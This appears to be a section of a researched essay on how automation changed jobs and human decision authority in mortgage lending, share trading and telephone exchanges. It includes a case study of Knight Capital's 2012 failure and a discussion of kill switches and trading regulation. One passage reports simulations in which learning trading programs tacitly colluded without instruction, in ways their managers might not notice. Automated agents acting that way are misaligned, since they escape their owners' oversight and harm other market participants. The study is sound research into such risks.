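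That discretion left room for racial bias. A well-known study from the early 1990s found that lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than similar white applicants. Bhutta and colleagues put the unexplained gap in 2018–19 at about 2 points for Black applicants and 1 for Hispanic applicants, and they think unrecorded differences in risk explain part of it. They attribute most of the decline to better compliance with fair-lending law. However, lenders were still more likely to overrule the software against minority applicants, and in favour of white applicants, when their recorded characteristics were the same.

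The objection about managers applies differently to mortgage lending, because many of the managers work for another company. Lenders' own underwriters used to interpret the guidelines. Now Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac build the risk models, and a lender that wants to sell them its loans has good reason to follow the results. After house prices collapsed in the late 2000s, the two companies more often made lenders buy back loans that broke their guidelines, so lenders followed the guidelines more carefully.

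People at Freddie Mac had strong strategic control, at least in the 1990s. They could read the worksheet, test it against real defaults and decide how far to relax the standards as their confidence grew. They set the goal but took much of the rule from the data. For example, they learned from the model that income mattered less than they had thought, and changed their policy. Lenders and borrowers were in a weaker position because the programs were secret. After complaints in 2000, Freddie Mac listed the 14 factors in its program but gave only limited information about their weights.

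### Did the number of loan officers grow?

If software had simply replaced the people who approved loans, their number should have fallen after 1995. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted loan officers in several ways, and the counts disagree.

| | Survey of employers | Survey of households (full-time, with credit counsellors) | Occupational handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 203,530 | 304,000 | – |
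| 2002 | 218,470 | 326,000 | 255,000 (with loan counsellors) |
| 2005 | – | 387,000 | – |
| 2006 | 359,260 | – | – |
| 2007 | 356,990 | – | – |
| 2010 | – | – | 289,400 |
| 2018 | 304,950 | – | – |
| 2025 | – | – | 283,000 |

In the employer survey, employment rose 77% in six years, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* to its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2006*. Most of the increase came after the *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* figures. Growth had stopped by *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, and the Bureau's 2018 count was 15% below the peak. In the household survey, published in FRED's *Employed full time* (2025), employment rose only 27% between 2000 and 2005.

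The rise began at least five years after Desktop Underwriter appeared and coincided with a housing boom. Foote and colleagues show that the number of home-purchase loans climbed steadily from 1990 to 2005 and dropped sharply after 2007. The software made each loan quicker to process, and in *Loan Counselors and Officers* the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected this to hold job growth to an average rate even as demand for loans rose. For a few years, demand outweighed the time saved and employment grew. Afterwards, the handbook's figures hardly changed, from 289,400 in its *Loan Officers* page for 2010 to 283,000 in its *Loan Officers* page for 2025. The table doesn't cover 1995 to 1999, when lenders were adopting the software. So the claim that employment grew as software took over approvals holds for the early 2000s but doesn't describe the last three decades.

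Even the early growth was partly in other kinds of lending. The totals include people who arrange business loans and car loans, and in 1999 mortgage banks and brokers employed only 82,920 loan officers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1999 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. (Ordinary banks employed more, some of whom also handled mortgages.)

The job title is an even bigger problem, because the Bureau counts underwriters as loan officers, along with people who find customers, collect their documents and chase late payments. Bhutta and colleagues note that in mortgage lending, the loan officer who deals with the borrower does not make the final credit decision. A lender could therefore hire ten salespeople, lose five underwriters and report five more loan officers. The Bureau says that software may handle the whole assessment for simple consumer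 loans, while a loan officer still guides the applicant through it.

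## How share-trading desks lost their traders

US loan officers are hard to count because the job title covers several kinds of work. The fall in headcount at Goldman Sachs's share-trading desk in New York also depends on who is counted. Nearly everyone called a trader left and programs took over the trading, but the fall is much smaller if the count includes the engineers who support the programs. The US securities industry as a whole has grown since the desk's peak.

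### Counting Goldman's traders

The desk traded *cash equities*, which are ordinary shares rather than options or other contracts based on shares. Goldman executives gave three different counts of the desk's traders.

| Count given in | Traders before | Traders after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 600 (2000) | fewer than 10 | over 98% |
| 2017 | 600 (2000) | 2 | 99.7% |
| 2018 | 500 ("15-20 years ago") | 3 | 99.4% |

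Marty Chavez, then Goldman's deputy chief financial officer, gave the 2017 count at a Harvard symposium that MIT Technology Review covered. Business Insider India's *One statistic perfectly encapsulates the impact of technology on Wall Street jobs* (2015) took the 2015 count from a note that Credit Suisse analysts wrote after talking to Chavez. David Solomon, then Goldman's president, gave the last count at a conference, where Bloomberg (2018) quoted him.

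The counts agree closely, but two come from the same person and so aren't independent, and Solomon's sounds like an estimate from memory. They may also cover slightly different jobs. MIT Technology Review described people who bought and sold shares on clients' orders, while the other two counts are of market makers, who quote prices at which they will buy and sell. The counts therefore don't show that Goldman hired a trader between 2017 and 2018.

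The desk was at its largest in 2000, at the end of a boom in technology shares. Measuring from that peak exaggerates the decline only slightly. If the desk had started with 300 traders, a drop to two would still be a fall of 99.3%.

Counting the engineers makes a much bigger difference. In 2017, 200 engineers supported the trading programs, so 202 people were doing the desk's work, and the fall in headcount was 66% rather than 99.7%. The engineers should be counted if headcount means everyone who does a kind of work.

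A fall of two thirds may be too low an estimate, because the 600 leaves out anyone who supported the traders in 2000. If the desk had 100 engineers and clerks then, it went from 700 people to 202, a fall of 71%. If the 200 engineers spent only half their time on this desk's programs, the equivalent of 102 people remained, 83% fewer than 600. Chavez said Goldman had consistently found in currency trading that one engineer could replace four traders, which would be a fall of 75%.

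The count of two traders probably also leaves out other people who dealt with clients. Electronic trades brought in nearly 45% of the industry's revenue from cash equities trading in 2017, according to Coalition, a research firm that MIT Technology Review cites. More than half therefore still came from trades that people handled. Goldman may have been further ahead than the industry, but it's hard to believe that two people handled all of its non-electronic trades. Salespeople who took clients' calls may have handled some of them without counting as traders.

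### How programs took over the trading

Suppose that in 2000 a pension fund wanted to sell 500,000 shares trading at about $40 each. It could phone a trader at Goldman and ask for a price. If the trader offered $39.80 and the fund accepted, Goldman paid $19.9 million and took the risk that the price would fall before it could resell the shares. A good quote depended on how easily the shares would sell, whether another client wanted them and whether the fund might know something the trader didn't.

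The fund could instead keep the shares and pay Goldman a commission to sell them gradually. The trader then had to judge how many to sell at a time. Selling too fast would push the price down, and selling too slowly would leave more time for bad news to arrive.

If Goldman had bought the shares itself, they became part of the desk's *inventory*, the shares it owned. The trader had to decide how quickly to sell them and whether to reduce the risk in the meantime, such as by betting against similar companies.

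Electronic markets took over most of the quoting. An electronic exchange lists all current offers to buy and sell a share, and its software matches each new order with the best price on the list, so someone selling 200 shares doesn't need to ask anyone for a quote. Many of the offers come from market-making programs, which can revise their prices for thousands of different shares whenever the market moves.

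Quoting by hand also became less profitable. In 2001 US exchanges finished switching from fractions of a dollar to cents, which cut the smallest possible gap between the buying and selling price from 6.25 cents to one cent. A trader who bought 1,000 shares at the lower price and sold them at the higher one had made at least $62.50 before the change, but could make as little as $10 after it.

Execution programs replaced traders' judgement about order size. A common type spreads an order over the day in proportion to the usual trading volume. If 12% of a day's trading in the company's shares usually takes place in the first half-hour, the program sells 12% of the pension fund's 500,000 shares then, or 60,000. It adjusts if the market is busier or quieter than expected. The client can set how fast the program sells, which used to be part of the trader's judgement.

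Inventory can follow a formula too. Suppose a market-making program offers to buy at $39.99 and sell at $40.01, and lowers both prices by one cent for every 10,000 shares it has bought and not yet resold. After buying 20,000 shares, it offers to buy at $39.97 and sell at $39.99. Fewer people will now sell to it and more will buy from it, so its inventory tends to shrink. If the inventory reaches a set limit, the program stops buying. (Real programs use more complicated formulas, but the principle is the same.)

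Buying a pension fund's whole block of shares at one price is harder to automate than making markets in small trades. A market-making program can take small risks thousands of times a day and lose little on any one of them, while a single bad block can cost millions. The seller's reasons for trading also matter more with a block, and they may not show up in market data.

According to MIT Technology Review, programs first replaced traders where the market price was easy to find, as it is for most shares. They took over trading in currencies and corporate debt later because these trade through less transparent networks of dealers. In those markets, designers tried to make the programs imitate human traders as closely as possible, much as mortgage lenders had once tried to copy their underwriters.

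Automated trading is also easier to evaluate than automated moderation, which helps explain why the number of traders fell while the number of Facebook reviewers grew. A bank can compare an execution program's results with the market price the same day and quickly find out whether the program does better than its traders. A moderation program has no such benchmark, so Facebook still needed its reviewers' judgement. On Goldman's desk, which went from 600 traders to two, almost no orders still needed a trader. Assuming each trader handled as many orders as before, the proportion that needed one fell 300-fold if the total number of orders stayed the same, and 3,000-fold if it grew tenfold.

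### Where the jobs went

The claim that trading jobs vanished is true of Goldman's desk, partly true of the occupation and false of the securities industry.

| | Around 2000 | Latest count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders on Goldman's New York desk | 600 | 2 (2017) | −99.7% |
| The same desk, including engineers in 2017 | at least 600 | 202 (2017) | about −66% or more |
| Traders and brokers on the New York Stock Exchange floor | 5,000 | about 500 (2026) | −90% |
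| Securities jobs in New York City | 201,100 | 207,400 (2025) | +3% |

The best figures on the occupation are for the exchange floor, where banks sent many of their orders. Floor brokers carried the orders to a *specialist*, who ran the market in a particular share. Kenny Polcari, a floor trader interviewed in Fortune's *A day in the quiet life of a NYSE floor trader* (2013), started with phones but no screens, and used separate paper pads for buying, selling and cancelling.

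The New York Stock Exchange began offering customers a choice between a person and a purely electronic trade, at first for only two companies' shares. That day, Scott (2006) spoke to Ted Weisberg, who had worked on the floor for more than 35 years, for *Will NYSE traders leave the floor?* Weisberg explained that floor brokers were useful to clients because they knew who was buying and selling and could perhaps negotiate a better price.

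The floor lost brokers quickly over the next few years. According to Financial Planning's *NYSE Brokers Dwindle to 800*, 1,366 brokers held seats just before the exchange became a public company, and only about 800 remained a few years later. By then, the floor's share of trades in the exchange's listed stocks had fallen from 80% in 2004 to less than half, and specialists had gone from taking part in one trade in seven to one in 30. In 2010 about 1,500 people in all roles worked on the floor, half as many as a decade earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010).

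Vital City, a New York policy magazine, says 5,000 people worked in trading and broking on the floor before the millennium and a tenth as many do now. The Los Angeles Times figure implies only 3,000 in about 2000, so the two figures probably cover different years or different jobs. If 3,000 is the better starting point, the fall to about 500 is 83% rather than 90%.

Competition accounts for some of these losses. The New York Stock Exchange handled more than three quarters of US share trades in about 2005 and a third in 2009, the Los Angeles Times reported, as customers moved to newer electronic exchanges. Because these rivals were electronic too, automation was still behind much of the decline, but the number of people on one floor doesn't show how much of it was due to competition and how much to the exchange's own computers.

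In March 2020 the exchange closed its floor because of Covid but kept trading. Flanagan (2020), in *Trading Loses 'Color'*, described the human traders as a supplement to the machines. The closure showed that the market could run without them for a while, but finding out whether they affected prices would require comparing trades from before and after the floor closed.

But floor traders are only part of the occupation. Thousands of people still work in trading at banks, funds and specialist firms, though more of them now work with programs.

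### A record number of securities jobs

New York City had 201,500 securities jobs in 2024, just above the previous record of 201,100 in 2000, according to eFinancialCareers, a finance jobs site. (Vital City gives 200,300 for 2000, but it also says employment is now 3.1% above that peak, which fits 201,100 better.) Goldman's desk was also at its largest in 2000, and almost all its traders had gone long before the industry passed that year's record.

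The first estimate for 2025 suggested that job growth had stopped. *Wall Street bonuses surge 9% to record US$49.2 billion in 2025* (Bautzer, 2026) reported a preliminary count of 198,200 jobs, down 1.6%, which the state comptroller expected to revise upwards. Early estimates for the industry had often been too low before (Covering Companies, 2025). *Wall Street bonanza!* (Kelly, 2026) gave the later figure of 207,400, up 2.9% on the earlier count for 2024. Anyone who cited the preliminary figure in March as evidence that AI was replacing bankers would have been citing a fall in employment that later data showed as a rise.

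The city's total also understates national growth, because many jobs moved elsewhere. Vital City reports that New York had just under a quarter of US securities jobs in 2000, which implies a national total of a little over 800,000. By December 2024 the total was 1,132,500, according to *The Street The City The State* (2025), a report from SIFMA, the industry's trade association. Kelly reports that Texas alone added 18,800 securities jobs between 2019 and 2025.

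The growth doesn't mean that displaced traders found new jobs in the industry. "Securities" covers financial advice, fund management and much other work besides trading. New York State had 223,600 securities jobs in 2025, but only about 106,000 were in investment banking and securities intermediation, which includes firms like Goldman, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* (2026). Even this narrower figure includes many people who have never placed a trade. Solomon said Goldman had more employees working on regulation than before.

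Vital City describes newspaper advertisements from the 1980s for margin clerks, vault clerks and runners, who helped an industry that still relied on paper. Many of those jobs no longer exist. The average bonus rose from $13,970 in 1985, or about $44,100 in today's money, to $246,900 in 2025. By 2003 New York had 23% fewer securities jobs than at its 2000 peak, and most of the lost jobs were middle-class and working-class ones. Automation can't explain all of that fall, because the technology crash and the attacks of September 2001 contributed to it, and firms moved some jobs to cheaper offices in New Jersey and Connecticut.

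### Jane Street

Some of the new trading jobs are at firms that built their businesses around electronic markets. Jane Street, the most successful of them, makes markets in shares, bonds, options, currencies and commodities around the world. According to Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at Jane Street Group?* (2026), the firm started in 2000, the year Goldman's desk was at its peak.

Sen (2026) reported for Reuters that Jane Street earned a record $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025 with 3,500 employees. That is about $11.3 million per employee. JPMorgan Chase, a much larger company, earned $35.8 billion from trading. Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading, Jane Street's closest rivals among electronic trading firms, earned just over $12 billion each.

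Revenue per employee is a poor measure of how much work software has taken over from people. Jane Street trades with its own money, so its revenue depends heavily on how much capital it puts at risk and how the markets move. Part of the firm also holds positions for weeks or months, unlike Goldman's old desk. International Business Times UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026) reports that Jane Street lost $15 billion in July 2026. That is more than $4 million per employee in one month, and presumably the loss didn't reflect a drop in automation. Even after the loss, revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was over $40 billion, more than in all of 2025.

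Jane Street has kept hiring. *Jane Street's UK pay* (McMurray, 2026) reports that the firm's London business grew by more than 100 people to 790, citing accounts it filed in September 2026. Revelio Labs estimates that the whole firm grew from 2,702 employees in 2023 to 3,206 in March 2026. Reuters puts the total at 3,500, so Revelio's estimate is more useful for the trend than for the exact size. Jane Street had 126 open positions in 2026, 12% fewer than the year before. IMC, an Amsterdam-based competitor, hired more than 450 people in 2025 and reached 1,900 staff, according to eFinancialCareers' *Electronic trading firm IMC hired 450+ people*.

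Many of these people aren't traders. eFinancialCareers reports that of the 688 people Jane Street employed in London in 2024, 286 worked in technology, 226 in trading and 176 in infrastructure. If a third of its worldwide staff also worked in trading, it had about 1,150 people in those jobs, nearly twice as many as Goldman's desk had in 2000. This comparison is rough because Jane Street trades many more kinds of assets in many more places, but it shows that counting one bank's traders can miss jobs that have appeared at another firm.

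The new jobs differ from the old ones. In *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, McMurray describes growing demand for machine-learning staff, who build trading models, and for hardware engineers, who get the most out of the data centres. A floor broker skilled at reading a crowd's mood would need a lot of retraining for either job.

Many of the people taking such jobs are new to finance. eFinancialCareers' *How much experience do staff at electronic trading firms really have?* (2026) covered 3,771 people at seven electronic trading firms who were registered with the US brokerage regulator. More than a quarter had worked in finance for less than two years, so they can't have been among the traders Goldman lost before 2017.

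## Who controls an automated trading operation

After a trading desk automates, the few people who remain still choose what the programs trade, how much money they may risk and whether they run. These people therefore keep most strategic control, as is commonly claimed. But the authority to stop a program is of little use if they can't do it in time. In 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million after its software traded erratically for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault. Control is also weaker at firms whose software develops its own strategies, because even its designers may be unable to explain its trades.

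### Who decides at each step

A firm that trades futures on a share index, which are contracts whose price follows the index, might use a rule-based system or a learning system. In a rule-based system, a trader thinks of a strategy and programmers turn it into code. In a learning system, people give a model market data and a goal, and the model develops its own trading rules. Borch and Min (2022) drew this distinction in *Machine learning and social action in markets* after 213 interviews with people in the industry, 94 of them at firms that use machine learning.

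| Step | Rule-based system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a market | People | People |
| Choosing data and a signal | People | People choose the data, and the model finds the signal |
| Fitting the model | People write the rule and adjust its settings | Software, within a design that people choose |
| Setting position and loss limits | People | People |
| Placing orders | Software | Software |
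| Monitoring | People and software | People and software |
| Shutting down | People, or software at a preset limit | People, or software at a preset limit |

People choose which markets to trade, but partly to suit the software. An executive interviewed for *Structured interviews of computer-based traders* (Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra, 2012) said automated traders favoured share indices because a single company's actions could suddenly move its share price in ways a program wasn't designed to recognise.

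A *signal* is a pattern that helps predict the price. MacKenzie (2019), in *How Algorithms Interact*, describes signals that compare the shares people want to buy with the shares on offer, giving less weight to orders further from the best price. Suppose buyers want 600 shares at their best price and 200 at one cent less, while sellers offer 300 at their best price and 1,000 at one cent more. If orders a cent away count for half, the program compares 700 with 800 and predicts a fall. If they count for a quarter, it compares 650 with 550 and predicts a rise. A trader who changes that weight alters every later order that depends on it, so the change is a rule decision. Another executive told Beunza and colleagues that traders constantly adjust such weights.

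Once a trading program is running, people rarely take part in individual trades. MacKenzie, who interviewed 185 people involved in automated trading, found that many of these programs run in no more than 15 data centres worldwide. The few people who work in those buildings are mainly security and maintenance staff.

Traders watch the automated trading from another location. One firm called them "anti-traders" because their job was to wind down the firm's positions when the market behaved oddly or a system failed. Software also makes some of these decisions. One executive described a model that sells its holdings when a sharp price move makes its forecasts less certain.

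Far fewer people may control strategy than still work in automated trading. At one firm in the study, each researcher knew only the signals they had built, and just one or two people could see how the whole system fitted together. The firm wanted to prevent anyone who left from copying it. Some smaller brokers used programs built by larger ones. An interviewee recalled asking a fund's head of trading how far the fund's trading costs differed from its estimates. She answered "zero", then asked whether a hundredth of a percent sounded reasonable. She had formal authority over the fund's trading but apparently lacked the knowledge to judge how well its programs were doing.

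### Refusing a profitable model

The best evidence that managers have real authority is a case in which they overruled their own specialists. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) reports an interview with a researcher at a large UK hedge fund whose team had built its best model ever. Tests on ten years of past data suggested the model would be profitable, but senior managers refused to use it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from.

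Their caution was reasonable. A model can perform well in tests because it has learned random quirks of old prices that won't recur, a problem known as *overfitting*. Developers check for this by testing the model on data kept out of its training, but overfitting may be harder to detect if they can't see what the model has learned. They also can't easily predict how the model will behave in a crisis. Hansen and Borch interviewed 45 people who worked with machine learning, and 12 of them raised overfitting as a concern.

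Not every firm insists on an explanation. Hansen and Borch found a smaller number that had committed entirely to complex models. According to the University of Copenhagen (2026), Borch describes firms that build models to generate their strategies, in systems that even their designers find increasingly hard to understand. Some firms try to recover an explanation afterwards. *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (Borch and Min, 2022) follows one firm's attempt to explain its neural network's predictions.

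People at such a firm can still change the model's goal, its data or the amount of money it may risk, but unlike the trader who changed a weight, they can't predict how most of these changes will affect its trades. Limits are an exception, because if managers cap a position at 1,000 contracts and the software enforces the cap, the position can't exceed it, whatever the model calculates. But ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge* points out that it is hard to choose the right controls for a system that nobody understands.

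### The legal duty to stay in control

US and EU law both require people to set limits on trading software, and both hold firms responsible when those limits fail. The US Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in November 2010, six months after a sudden market crash.

A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block duplicate orders, orders with obviously wrong prices or sizes, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit. At least once a year it must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with these requirements. The law therefore makes a particular person answerable for software that may place millions of orders without human approval.

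MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has since 2018 required firms that use trading algorithms to test and monitor them, set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. A supplementary regulation also requires a *kill function*, which lets a firm immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders in an emergency. Cancelling them doesn't undo earlier trades, so somebody still has to deal with whatever the firm has already bought or sold.

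MiFID II leaves much of the detail to firms. Min and Borch (2022) note in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* that the directive doesn't define "suitable" risk controls or proper monitoring. They think a firm could formally comply without making the market much more stable.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

When Knight's software failed on 1 August 2012, the firm handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares and had been subject to the Market Access Rule for more than a year. This account comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

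The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it when an order was complete. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the program bought 100 at a time, the counter would stop it after ten purchases. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

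This did no harm until 2012, when Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

| Time on the US east coast | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages, on seven of eight servers |
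| 1 August, 8:01 am | An internal system starts emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled" |
| By 9:30 am | Staff have received 97 of these emails, and nobody has acted on them |
| 9:30 am | The market opens, and senior staff see a large volume of positions building up |
| Over the next 45 minutes or so | Engineers look for the cause while the program keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven good servers, which makes the problem worse |
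| About 10:15 am | Knight stops the orders |

The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake.

Knight's managers and engineers had the authority to stop the program throughout. They had early evidence of trouble, but it was hard to interpret. The positions were building up in an account that also held trades from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The monitoring screen had no automatic alarm, didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system.

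Removing the new code was a reasonable guess, since Knight had only just installed it. But the seven servers had been working correctly because of that code. Without it, incoming orders activated Power Peg on those servers too. The engineers had full power to change the system but wrongly predicted what the change would do. People had written this rule-based program line by line, so people can lose track of what their software will do even when it doesn't use machine learning.

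An automatic limit could have acted much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed it about one second after the market opened. But the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, so it knew how to build such a control.

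The chief executive was legally answerable for Knight's controls and had to certify them, but this didn't add much oversight either. In its compliance review, Knight had mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order program itself failed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. He didn't notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar mistake.

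Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data to quote prices in a live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't broadly review whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was nearly 40 times as large, and Knight soon merged with a competitor. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

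### How long a careful firm takes

Knight was badly prepared, so Tyler Capital, a firm that took unusual care, is a better test. Min and Borch spent several days at the London firm, which had about 50 people and had traded only through machine learning since 2014. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables linking it to Chicago. The firm's program kept trading from a server near the exchange, but staff in London could no longer watch it closely.

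The firm learned of the problem from an automatic alert. The head of trading followed a prepared procedure, tried a slower monitoring tool from the exchange and decided it wasn't good enough. He then used the kill switch, even though the program had made no errors. The whole response took almost 30 minutes.

Staff might well have acted faster if the program had been losing money. Still, at the pace of Knight's faulty program, 30 minutes is enough for about 2.7 million trades. (Min and Borch acknowledge that Tyler Capital had an interest in looking careful, but they checked its account against internal documents and interviews across the firm. They also consider it more careful than most.)

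Banks that finance trading firms can provide another check. Hansen and Borch describe a bank that built a model to detect unusual trading by its clients. If a client that normally makes one trade a second suddenly makes 10,000, the head of the bank's risk team wants to phone and ask whether something is wrong. The call may alert the client to a fault, but its program could make many thousands more trades before anyone answers.

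Even if every firm can stop its own programs, the programs' combined effect may be outside any one firm's control. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US markets lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour. According to US regulators, the crash began when a program sold 75,000 index futures for a fund. Other programs responded by selling too, which pushed prices down further.

Firms' own safeguards may then have made things worse. The New York Stock Exchange's public price data fell an average of more than 20 seconds behind for some shares, and many programs stopped trading because their data sources didn't match. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but it left fewer buyers in a falling market. The regulators concluded that these pauses weren't a dominant cause, but later researchers disagreed. Prices recovered after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading for five seconds.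 The people who write an exchange's rules can therefore have a kind of control that no single trading firm has.

### Collusion that nobody ordered

Loss limits and kill switches deal with software that does something obviously harmful. Software could also make money in a way its owners never chose and might not notice. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found an example in simulations. They took a standard economic model of a market in which some traders know more than others about an asset's value, and replaced the better-informed traders with programs that learn by trial and error. Yang's (2025) commentary on the research describes the method as Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates how profitable each possible action is in each situation, and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate.

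Traders who know that a share is too cheap want to buy it, but their buying raises the price. Suppose two programs have detected that a share is worth $1.20 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy in total raises the price by one cent. In this simplified example, both programs pay the final price.

| | Shares each program buys | Price rise | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
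| The programs compete | 40,000 | $0.80 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 30,000 | $0.60 | $18,000 |

Both do better if they both hold back, but each can make more by buying more while the other holds back. If one buys 45,000 shares while the other still buys 30,000, the first makes $20,250 and the second only $13,500. Without an agreement, they would probably stop holding back.

In simulations, Dou and colleagues found that trading programs kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating, and they identified two ways this could happen. One is a *price-trigger* strategy, in which each program holds back until an unusual price suggests that another has traded too much. It then trades aggressively for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable. The programs used this strategy when there was little random trading to obscure what the others were doing, and when many investors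 paid little attention to information about the asset's value.

Under other conditions, the programs placed smaller orders because of a bias in how they learned. A program that lost money on a large order through bad luck might avoid large orders in future. If a large order did well through good luck, the program would try it again and soon correct its estimate. Bad luck therefore had a more lasting effect, and the programs became too cautious. Because they were all cautious, they all made more money.

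Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, because the word normally means a secret agreement and the researchers say there was no "agreement, communication, or intent". He has a point about the word, but the result is important for human control because the programs reached an outcome that nobody intended.

The simulations show why this could be hard to notice, since a manager would see steady profits and no breach of any loss limit. They don't show that it happens on real exchanges, where there are many more competitors and conditions keep changing. It might also be hard to deal with legally. MacKenzie notes that courts have traditionally asked what a human intended in cases of market manipulation, and here there might be no such intention.

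### Fast decisions and slow ones

People's control over trading software depends heavily on how much time they have.

| Decision | Who makes it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Placing or cancelling an order | Software | Microseconds at the fastest firms |
| Stopping at a preset limit | Software, using a limit people chose | Potentially under a second |
| Responding to an unexpected fault | People | About 30 minutes at Tyler Capital and 45 at Knight |
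| Changing programs after a change in enforcement | People | Weeks |

The claim that people keep strategic control is strongest when they have days or weeks to act. One example involves *spoofing*, which is placing orders that a trader plans to cancel, in order to mislead others about supply and demand. Chicago traders had long tolerated it, and one told MacKenzie in 2014 that most new orders in the futures market were fake. The first US criminal prosecution for spoofing began that October. Within three weeks, the same trader's firm was detecting much less of it, presumably because people had changed their programs or switched them off. This is one firm's observation, and the trader said subtler tricks were replacing the old ones, but it suggests that people could quickly change the software's behavior once they had a strong reason to.

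Large banks have also changed how other firms' trading programs behave. They persuaded some currency-trading venues to give the banks' software extra time, sometimes a full second, to accept or reject each trade. Faster firms had been making money from prices the banks were slow to update, and after this change they largely switched to other strategies.

The claim is weakest when software does something its owners didn't anticipate and no preset limit covers it. Better limits could probably have stopped Knight's program within seconds. They wouldn't stop programs that earn extra profits by all trading less aggressively, because someone would first have to suspect that the profits were too high.

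## Sectors where jobs and authority moved together or the direction is disputed

Share trading and content moderation became well-known examples partly because they are surprising, and surprising cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. Suppose jobs and authority moved in the same direction in 80 of 100 industries and in opposite directions in the other 20. If writers described 15 of the 20 but only five of the 80, jobs and authority would have moved in opposite directions in three quarters of the published cases but only one fifth of all industries.

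The choice of dates can also mislead. Content moderation is an example of divergence if the comparison ends in 2022, but jobs and human decisions have since fallen together at TikTok and Meta.

Telephone exchanges, radiology and military targeting are useful comparisons because none of them clearly shows employment and human decision authority moving in opposite directions. They aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common that divergence is.

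### Telephone operators

In a manual telephone exchange, a lamp lit up on the switchboard when a caller lifted the receiver, and an operator asked for the number. She checked that the line was free, connected the two lines with a cord and rang the other telephone. By the 1920s, operators at AT&T, which ran most of the US network, were connecting more than 60 million calls a day. They once made up over half of the company's workforce, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024).

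A telephone operator had little discretion over an ordinary call, but she decided which waiting caller to answer first and what to do if someone didn't know the number. She could also put a call through to the wrong person. According to a popular story, Almon Strowger, an undertaker, invented an automatic switch because he suspected that operators were sending his customers to a competitor.

In the dial version of Strowger's system, a caller who dialled a 4 sent four electrical pulses down the line, which moved a switch four steps. Each further digit narrowed the choice until the switches reached a single line. Nobody at the exchange handled the call. Engineers had already decided the rules for routing calls when they numbered the lines and wired the switches.

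AT&T's Bell companies did not reply when Strowger offered to sell them his technology, according to the Richmond Fed. Their managers valued operators' flexibility and disliked making customers do more of the work by dialling. Feigenbaum and Gross explain that AT&T also could not replace the operators without changing much else, because call switching was tied to nearly every other part of its business. Strowger's switch dates from the 1880s, but AT&T only began to automate in the late 1910s and took decades to finish.

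Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced mechanical switching in over half of the US telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses differences in when cities switched to measure the effect on young women, for whom telephone operating was one of the most common jobs. Automation eliminated most of these jobs, but young women who reached working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job, because clerical and service work grew. Women who were already operators did worse. Linked census records show that ten years later they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

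Telephone exchanges are therefore a clear example of jobs and case decisions disappearing together. The loss of operators' jobs was enough to infer correctly that people at the exchange were deciding less. The total number of young women in work would not have shown this, so the count has to cover the right occupation.

The loss of human authority was also small. Much of what operators decided was routine, and some of those decisions passed to callers, who no longer depended on an operator to get the number right. People at AT&T still decided how the network worked.

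### Radiologists

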